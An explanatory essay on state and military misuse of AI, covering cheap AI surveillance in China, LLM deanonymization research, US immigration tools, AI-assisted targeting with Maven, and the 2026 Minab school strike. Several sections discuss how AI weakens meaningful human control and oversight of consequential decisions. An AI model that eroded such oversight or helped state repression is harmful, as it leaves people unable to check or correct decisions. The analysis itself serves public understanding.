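# How governments and militaries could misuse AI, and what happens to oversight when AI outperforms people

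## What is the argument, and why is the state a special case?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in policing, border control, espionage and war, for tasks such as recognising faces, transcribing speech, sorting intelligence reports and proposing targets. China's government has built AI into its surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Israel's armed forces used AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza, as the United States did in its 2026 war with Iran. Critics of these uses worry about faulty software, but they also argue that AI lets a government do more to people with less help from other people, and that it makes the government's decisions harder to check.

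The argument has four premises:

1. States have a motive to watch, coerce and kill, and a long record of abusing their power to do so.
2. AI removes the need for much of the labour and cooperation that used to limit them.
3. The checks that remain depend on people who can understand a decision, refuse to carry it out, or answer for it afterwards.
4. As AI comes to perceive, act and reason better than those people, it weakens them in all three roles.

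Few people dispute the first premise as history, but they disagree about which states to worry about. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, then non-democratic countries that host large datacenters, then AI companies themselves. Amodei has a commercial interest in part of this ranking, since he uses it to argue against selling advanced chips to China. But he puts democracies second, because their safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens may not hold when the tools need so few operators, a concern that leads into the next premise.

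Anthropic explains the second premise in the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. People who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and when enough of them refused, the attempt failed. If AI can do their work, their cooperation is no longer needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the point to existing dictatorships, where even the ruler relies on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. This is still mostly a forecast. AI already replaces some of the people who carry out surveillance and sort information, but no government has an army that runs without soldiers, and Amodei describes drone warfare as not yet fully autonomous.

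The fourth premise could come true without anyone meaning harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how a series of sensible-looking decisions could lead to it. A commander finds that an AI-run operation is faster and possibly cheaper than a human-run one, and turning it down starts to look irresponsible. Each choice like this makes operations more complex and opaque, until meaningful human oversight is no longer practical. The paper also notes that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons would leave any room for human disobedience.

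These premises can fail separately, and the danger depends on which one does. If the second is false and the fourth true, governments still need thousands of cooperating people, but those people can no longer follow what their machines are doing, and the main danger is accidents for which nobody is held responsible. If the second is true and the fourth false, a small group could act alone, but judges and auditors could still work out what it had done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sensibly places the burden of proof on anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Concentrated power does not by itself establish either, so they have to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail.

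There are plausible candidates for such means. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to take part even if Anthropic asks. This would restore the old check within the AI itself, provided that the training works and the government uses a model trained this way. AI could also strengthen the people in the third premise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which deals mainly with weaker states, suggests that AI might improve record keeping and reduce corruption, though it calls the idea speculative. In its account, much depends on whether AI supports human oversight or replaces it.

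### What a state can do that other misusers cannot

Criminals, companies and terrorists can misuse AI too. A state differs from them in four ways, and the first is that it commands force. A stalker can use face-recognition software to find someone, but the police can also arrest and hold her. Amodei makes a similar comparison with his own industry. He says AI companies have the datacenters and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

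A state also writes some of the rules that it is supposed to follow. In September 2026, a revised AI directive took effect at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement. The directive still prohibits improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but it allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to the wording quoted in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot set aside laws, regulations or government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that a waiver needs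 no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The power to waive is not proof that anyone has used it, but it lets the department exempt itself in advance from its own rule against mass monitoring, which a company bound by a government rule cannot do.

Rules can also fail to cover an agency that matters. The Pentagon's policy on weapons that operate by themselves is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. The executive can also rewrite the policy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Regular revision makes sense for a fast-moving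 technology, but it also lets the executive change the limits on its own conduct.

A government can also classify the evidence of what it did. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check military and intelligence work, and that the companies supplying the AI often cannot check it either, because contracts may forbid them to keep any data about how the customer uses it. Outsiders therefore tend to learn about state misuse late, through leaks, lawsuits or the damage it caused. The limited public evidence does not show whether misuse is rare or common.

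Finally, a state can compel its suppliers, either by passing a law that obliges them to sell or by seizing their goods. Amodei notes that some non-democratic governments could in principle seize foreign-built datacenters on their territory and run powerful models for their own ends, though this worries him less than countries such as China that develop such models themselves. In democracies the pressure is milder, and a company can at least try to refuse, as Anthropic did in its open dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, which was partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

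Because of these four powers, making AI obedient does not solve the problem. Researchers call an AI "aligned" when it pursues the goals people intended. Alignment is the remedy for an AI that might act against those goals, but Forethought observes that even a perfectly aligned AI is catastrophic if it loyally serves someone staging a coup.

### Abuse, recklessness and error

Misuse here means a state using AI in a way that breaks the law, violates rights or disregards the system's known limits. Legality alone would be too narrow a test, because the state makes the law. For example, Amodei says that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer the loyalties of most citizens.

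Abuse is deliberate misuse, in which the user intends the harm or rights violation, or knowingly accepts it. The surveillance of the Uyghurs is an example. Misuse is reckless when the user has no such purpose but disregards a known risk. An example would be an army whose tests show that its target-recognition software confuses ambulances with troop carriers in poor light, but whose officers use it at dusk anyway because they are behind schedule. An error is a harmful result that occurs even though the users took reasonable care. For example, a border agency might test its face-matching system and have an officer check every match, yet still detain a traveller who looks very much like a wanted man.

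Recklessness is probably the hardest of these to establish from outside, because it depends on what people knew. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These answers are not evidence of harm, since careful teams identify risks, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are non-binding guidance. The answers would matter more if commanders later fielded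 the systems without addressing the risks. How to classify the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also depends on what the planners knew and checked.

### What it means for AI to be better

AI superiority means that an AI system has a measured advantage over skilled people at a stated task. The task may involve perception, action or thought. A roadside camera reads the number plate of every passing car, even at night and at speed, when a police officer would miss most of them. A car's automatic emergency brake engages before the driver could move their foot. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats the world champion. The task has to be stated because an advantage at one task may not extend to another, and the same chess program cannot read a number plate.

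Perception, thought and action are also what a person needs to control anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. One requirement is a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. The loop breaks if a supervisor cannot see what the machine detects, or sees it too late to intervene. Control can therefore fail with AI far less capable than the superhuman general intelligence of popular debate. The paper adds that control is always relative to someone. This fits the state rather well, since the same change that gives a ruler control of a country may take it away from officers, judges and voters.

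### The kill chain and the loop

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, someone has to notice a vehicle, identify it, follow it, decide whether to attack, fire, and check what the attack did. Militaries can use AI at any of these steps.

Governments and militaries often use AI as a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or summarises while a person formally decides. That decision may be only a formality, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. An autonomous weapon goes further. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator can override but that don't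 need the operator's approval to attack.

A system with a human *in* the loop cannot act until someone approves, while one with a human *on* the loop acts unless someone stops it. If the operator is distracted for a minute, the first system waits for approval, but the second fires because nobody intervened.

Engineering does not determine which arrangement applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. This is some evidence against the idea that commands will inevitably hand over whatever a machine can do. It is less reassuring as a safeguard,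 because a change of policy could remove the operator without any change to the drone.

The categories are also hard to tell apart in use. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An article in Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets and whether the commander is responsible for an unlawful strike.

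For this reason, many people set a higher standard than having a human somewhere in the loop. From here on, "meaningful human control" means control by a person who has the time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome. An operator who has an approval button but no way to judge the recommendation is in the loop without having meaningful control.

### Three rules of war, and the case for better machines

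The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to a strike whether or not AI had a part in it. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they expect.
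- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

None of these rules guarantees that civilians will survive. Proportionality, for instance, depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect before the strike, so a strike may be lawful even if it kills civilians, or unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody.

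Defenders of military AI also base their strongest argument on these rules. People break them through fatigue, fear and anger as well as malice. A soldier at a checkpoint who thinks an approaching car may carry a bomb has a second or two to decide whether to fire, and his own life depends on the answer. A machine has no life to protect, so it could wait longer before firing. It could also compare several sensors at once and be as attentive in the twentieth hour as in the first. If such a system tells civilians from fighters more accurately than soldiers do, it will make fewer unlawful mistakes, and the duty to take feasible precautions may count in favour of using it. On this view, the system should be compared with soldiers as they are, and a human reviewer who overrules a more accurate system will sometimes kill the people the review was supposed to protect.

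This is a serious argument, and the fourth premise gives it some support, because both sides assume that machines will outperform people. The argument is strongest for harm caused by error and much weaker for deliberate abuse, since a system that identifies people more accurately also does so for a government that wants to find its critics. How widely it applies depends on how much of the harm that states do is accidental, and on whether systems that are accurate in tests stay accurate in war. Both are hard to measure from outside.

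## How does AI make surveillance and repression cheaper?

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people and had well over 150,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. It could tap phones and open letters, but people had to listen to the tapes and read the letters. AI can replace this kind of labour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) claims that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices rather than originating them, and greatly reduces the cost and labour of maintaining large-scale surveillance.

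Surveillance has four steps: collecting data, linking the records to one person, inferring what that person believes or plans, and acting on the result. AI saves much more labour at some steps than at others.

### Collecting data

Phones and cameras made it cheap to collect data on people before the recent advances in AI, but getting useful information from the recordings was still expensive. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, and nobody watches most of it.

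China built the world's largest camera network about a decade ago, mainly to recognise faces and number plates. Local authorities are now adding language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. An officer can type a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat, and the software finds matching clips. The software can also raise an alert when a crowd forms. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, told the newspaper that the old network was reactive and bad at guessing the intentions of people not already on a watch list.

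The Insider's *Китайские власти обновляют систему камер слежения за гражданами, внедряя в нее ИИ*, a Russian-language article on the same reporting, cites analysts' estimate that the first generation of equipment cost about 300 billion yuan. The upgrade costs less because the authorities are adding AI to a network they already own. Budgets in 12 recent tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Those tenders may not be typical, but even at 10 million yuan for each of China's roughly 2,800 county-level districts, the upgrade would cost about 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the estimate for the first generation.

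Private messages are another large source of information. Tencent, which runs the Chinese messaging app WeChat, has extended its monitoring from public posts to private chats, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study funded by the Human Rights Foundation. Simple filters look for listed words, which people avoid by using puns and euphemisms. Chinese protesters, for instance, have called a demonstration "a walk". A language model can take account of the rest of the conversation, so it has a better chance of working out whether "a walk" means a protest.

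The saving is easiest to see in an illustration. Suppose a government wants to read the messages of one million people, who each send 50 a day. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppose that the average message has 50 of them:

1,000,000 people × 50 messages × 50 tokens = 2.5 billion tokens a day

Prices differ widely between models, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, the model would cost $2,500 a day, or a quarter of a cent per person. People taking ten seconds to read each message would need about 17,400 eight-hour shifts a day. At 22 shifts a month each, the government would need about 24,000 readers. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese companies most often offer content reviewers the equivalent of $420 to $840 a month, so the readers would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million a month, compared with $75,000 for the model. Even at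 $10 per million tokens, the model would cost less than a tenth as much as the cheapest readers.

This estimate leaves out the costs of obtaining the messages, generating the model's written answers, paying staff to check what it flags, and processing the model's instructions. Sending 500 tokens of instructions with every message would multiply the bill by eleven, although an operator could avoid most of that increase by submitting a person's whole day of messages at once.

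### Linking records to one person

A message or a location is of limited use to the police until they know whose it is, but a few details can be enough to identify the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, and that four points in time and space single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. Those methods needed structured data. To identify the author of anonymous posts, an investigator had to read them and follow up the clues by hand, which was rarely worth the effort when the author was an ordinary person.

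Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, a professional network. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, gave an AI agent a description based on each user's posts, and let it search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying to unmask a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues but cost much more.

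The 67% probably overstates the danger to a careful dissident. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. In a harder test, they tried to match profiles of the same people across different film communities on Reddit. When they set their method so that 99% of its matches were right, it found only 2.8% of the true pairs, though an older method found none. Most of their tests also guaranteed that the right person was among the candidates, which police looking for the author of a leaflet can't assume.

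Suspected state operators are already using language models to compile files on people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an operation in China, apparently aligned with the government, that had used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), the operators compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of a Taiwanese church, Tibetan organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. They gathered birth dates, immigration dates, social-media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's view of who was responsible. Many of the targets lived outside China, where Chinese police cannot simply visit them, so cheap remote research is especially useful.

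### Inferring beliefs and plans

Companies make bold claims about what AI can infer about people, often with little evidence. At a police-equipment exhibition in Beijing in 2026, firms advertised cameras as able to measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026). These sales claims don't show that a camera can detect a motive. Ryan and colleagues describe a prison in Guangzhou whose facial-recognition roll call flags inmates who seem angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Even if the software correctly recognises an angry face, it can't identify the reason for the anger.

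Inference from written text is more plausible, at least in major languages. Ryan and colleagues found that commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because these languages have too few speakers to be profitable. The state is therefore paying for specialised models, with the stated aim of monitoring communications in those languages. Lopez reports in a student essay, *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, that the models he tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. He tested the models' own filters, not a police system, but the result suggests that AI monitoring of minority languages is weaker than many people assume. This weakness gives speakers some protection for as long as it lasts.

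False flags are also a problem in any search for something rare, however good the model. Suppose the police are looking for 1,000 people in a population of 10 million, and their detector finds 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About 99% of its flags would be wrong, even though most people would call the detector very accurate. The second row of the table shows the result if it wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else.

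| Share of other people wrongly flagged | Wanted people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 1,000 | about 50% |

The better detector saves about 99,000 people from being treated as suspects. If the 1,000 are planning bombings, this is good for nearly everybody. But if they are organising a banned trade union, the police can now find 990 of them by questioning about 2,000 people instead of about 101,000. Any detector that spares bystanders in this way also makes persecution more precise.

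The false alarms partly protected the organisers, but only because the police did not have time to follow them all up or were unwilling to punish that many innocent people. A government willing to punish them can use the worse detector too.

### Acting on the result

Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, is the clearest example. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that helps them conduct mass surveillance and decide whom to arrest. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk or mistook them for someone else, yet police had orders to follow the system without question. The faults may have been accidental, but ordering police to ignore them was a choice, which makes the result misuse and not just error.

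Purchasing records give a more recent picture of whom the Chinese state wants to watch. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, of 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, the latest from January 2026. The records contain phrases such as "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return". One refers to a separate alarm for identifying people who are not Han, China's ethnic majority, and it is hard to think of an innocent use for that. The records are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they could do, because the products may not have worked or even arrived.

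In other parts of China, AI speeds up ordinary law enforcement. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that officers in Hangzhou had arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes of the city's system recognising him in the street. Prosecutors in Anhui province use AI to help review cases of offences such as theft and dangerous driving, and reportedly spend 50% to 70% less time on them.

Shanghai has gone further with a case-handling system that, Ryan and colleagues report, recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison, or who wants to drop a case when it recommends prosecution, must explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. A person still decides, but leniency now takes extra work and leaves a record with the prosecutor's name on it. Two academics with inside access to a related Shanghai system found that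 prosecutors told defendants what it recommended without fully disclosing the data, method or accuracy figures behind the recommendation.

AI is only partly to blame for repression in Chinese courts. They acquitted only 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%, and software did not cause that. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI worsens existing threats in Chinese justice rather than creating new types of threat.

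Acting remains the most labour-intensive of the four steps, because police still have to make arrests and guards have to run prisons. So far, AI mostly saves labour in deciding where to send them. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, describes AI as a way for China's leaders to work around a fragmented security bureaucracy without restructuring it, but warns that this may create new vulnerabilities.

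### Does it reduce unrest?

The best quantitative evidence on whether government spending on surveillance achieves much comes from a study of facial recognition in China, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

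They found that unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next.

Measuring the effect of those purchases is harder. Since police buy more AI where there is more unrest, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Thunder and rain, for example, help to predict whether unrest will occur in a given place on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They then compared how much unrest the same protest-friendly weather produced in places with more and less police AI. Their main estimate, in standard deviations, is roughly:

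effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

Here A is the amount of AI the local police have already bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation more AI therefore cuts the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies makes it less likely that the places with more police AI were simply better governed.

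Prefectures did not receive the AI at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions it falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Fewer reported protests could mean that people were afraid to protest, or that the police had already detained the organisers. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

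In their data, police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This was before police had language models, so AI may save more labour now, but there is no comparable study to show it.

The spending also pays for better tools. Companies that won their first public-security contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. A government that buys surveillance software in response to protests can therefore help make it available elsewhere.

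### Censorship and propaganda

AI now does much of China's online censorship. It deletes obvious violations within seconds and makes other posts harder to find. Large companies also sell their censorship software to smaller ones, so a small forum can comply with the rules without building its own system.

But AI has not replaced human censors. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies still wanted reviewers with political judgement, because software struggles with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party allows. The reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, which helps engineers improve it. The software could eventually replace them, but the rules it has to learn keep changing.

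*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research that Russia's Oculus system automatically detects banned material and monitors the people who share it. Someone who reposts a banned article may therefore lose the post and also draw the authorities' attention. According to the same research, Venezuela may be using AI-generated newscasters to spread disinformation. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but that doesn't mean more people believe it.

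### Bought data and immigration enforcement in the United States

Democratic governments face stricter limits on what they can order companies to hand over, but they can also buy data. Phone apps and advertising firms collect people's location data, and data brokers sell it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it had bought. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, confirmed that US intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data and warned that it can reveal sensitive details of people's lives. Removing names from location data gives little protection, because four location points are usually enough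 to single out a phone, and its overnight location often reveals who owns it.

AI makes this kind of data more useful by combining it with other records. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within DHS that arrests and deports immigrants, gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS. The system is meant to help ICE decide whom to pursue first and track who has left the country. ICE officers have also used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face photographed in the street with government databases.

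Enforcing immigration law is a legitimate task, and the existence of these tools does not prove misuse. To judge how well the tools perform, outsiders would need to know how often they pick the wrong person and what officers do when that happens. The bigger worry is that ICE could use them for other purposes. An app that identifies someone who has overstayed a visa could also identify everyone at a protest against ICE. DHS has a rule against mass monitoring but can waive it.

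### The case for police use, and the reply

There are good reasons to let the police use such tools. China's camera upgrade followed a 2024 directive that the minister of public security issued after a series of violent attacks, and some of the new systems also look for people who may be about to jump off a bridge. A detective who can search a day's footage for a child in a yellow coat may find the child hours sooner. Counter-terrorism officers are looking for a few people among millions, so a more accurate detector would leave them with far fewer innocent people to investigate. AI could even be less intrusive than human readers, because if software checks a million messages and flags three, no officer needs to see the rest.

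This last argument holds only if the software discards the rest and the government keeps looking for the same thing. A model used to find bomb plots can be used the next day to find plans for a labor strike, without new equipment or informers, and the people whose messages it scans will not notice the change.

Critics also object that lawful collection can add up to mass surveillance. The police may lawfully film a street, read public posts and, as some agencies interpret the law, buy location data. An officer who combines all three to investigate one suspect is doing ordinary police work. If software does the same for the whole population, the government ends up with a record of where everyone goes, whom they meet and what they say, without breaking any rules. The law did not need to address this while it was too expensive to do. Lermen and colleagues call the protection that this expense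 gave people "practical obscurity" and argue that it no longer holds for those who post under pseudonyms. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance with its models reflects a similar concern.

One compromise is to regulate searches of camera footage as well as its collection. The police could keep their cameras but would need a judge's permission to follow a named person through the footage, with an exception for emergencies and a log of every search. The detective looking for the child would lose almost no time. To prevent mass surveillance, though, someone outside the police would need access to the log, and national-security agencies are often exempt from such inspection.

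## How do armed forces use AI to choose targets, and what has gone wrong?

Armed forces, like the police, use AI to search images and intelligence files, but the result can be an air strike rather than an arrest. The two best-documented cases are the American bombing of Iran in 2026 and Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. Both armed forces used decision-support systems, so a person formally approved the targets. People disagree about how meaningful that approval was, and about how much of the harm came from the software rather than the policies of those using it.

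### One target through the kill chain

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished.

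Suppose US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wants to destroy Iran's anti-ship missiles, and one possible target is a warehouse near the coast. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps in choosing targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. The warehouse may have been in the database for years. A program called Maven displays satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals together, and its image-recognition models mark objects in them, such as a truck that could carry a missile.

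Maven can then suggest the warehouse as a target, help staff rank it against others, and propose how to strike it, including the munition and fuel. Specialists called weaponeers traditionally match weapons to targets. A lawyer tells the commander what consequences the strike would have. Planners turn the list of targets into a war plan and then into orders for particular units. After the strike, Maven helps assess the damage. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official said that commanders can now go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system".

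Software therefore speeds up gathering data, preparing target lists, choosing weapons and assessing damage. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, and people also still give the legal advice and final approval. These human steps do not get faster just because the others did. Suppose 20 lawyers have 12 hours to review the targets for the first day of a war. They can spend 72 minutes on each target if there are 200, but only about 14 minutes if there are 1,000. The lawyers still review every target, but they have less of the time that meaningful human control requires.

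It is unclear how far AI has entered the legal review of strikes. Air Force Times reported that Claude, working inside Maven, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Defense One disputes part of this, reporting that Claude helps the other parts of Maven work together and makes the system easier to operate, but does not recommend targets. If Claude does draft the justifications, part of the lawyer's job becomes checking an argument that software has already written for the strike.

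AI is most useful for finding targets that move or that nobody knew about, such as a missile launcher on a truck. Analysts already know the location of a building on a list they have kept for years, but someone needs to check that the list still describes it correctly.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and called the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. The news outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

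The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by about 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website, but the main American intelligence database, which is used in targeting, still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

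At least one American analyst had noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the classification stayed the same.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise the targets. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

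The same officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

The Minab site also did not get a review from the teams whose job was to reduce civilian harm. The Biden administration had built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. They mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and officials attributed the lack of one both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the teams out of planning. It is unclear whether the teams would have spotted the school.

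According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". One source also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that the findings never reached the database.

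A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. So the check that some Centcom staff thought they had was technically possible, at least within a few months of the strike.

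Nearly all of the account of what happened inside Centcom comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, another agency or Hegseth's cuts. The Pentagon has not released its findings, which could confirm or correct that account. Investigators submitted findings to Centcom in April, and Centcom restricted access to a few officers, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that in October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news, citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not given a cause. The evidence that an American missile hit the school is stronger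 than the evidence about why, because it includes missile fragments and video that outside experts have examined.

### What AI contributed at Minab

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources, mostly former military officials, who said the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. People had failed to notice the new wall and entrance or to record the school in the database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school and software could have compared old satellite images with new ones. The military has such software, but his sources said reviewers send it a target when they notice an anomaly, so it is least useful when they miss one.

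Armed forces can also make this mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said its databases listed the embassy at an old address. China rejected that explanation.

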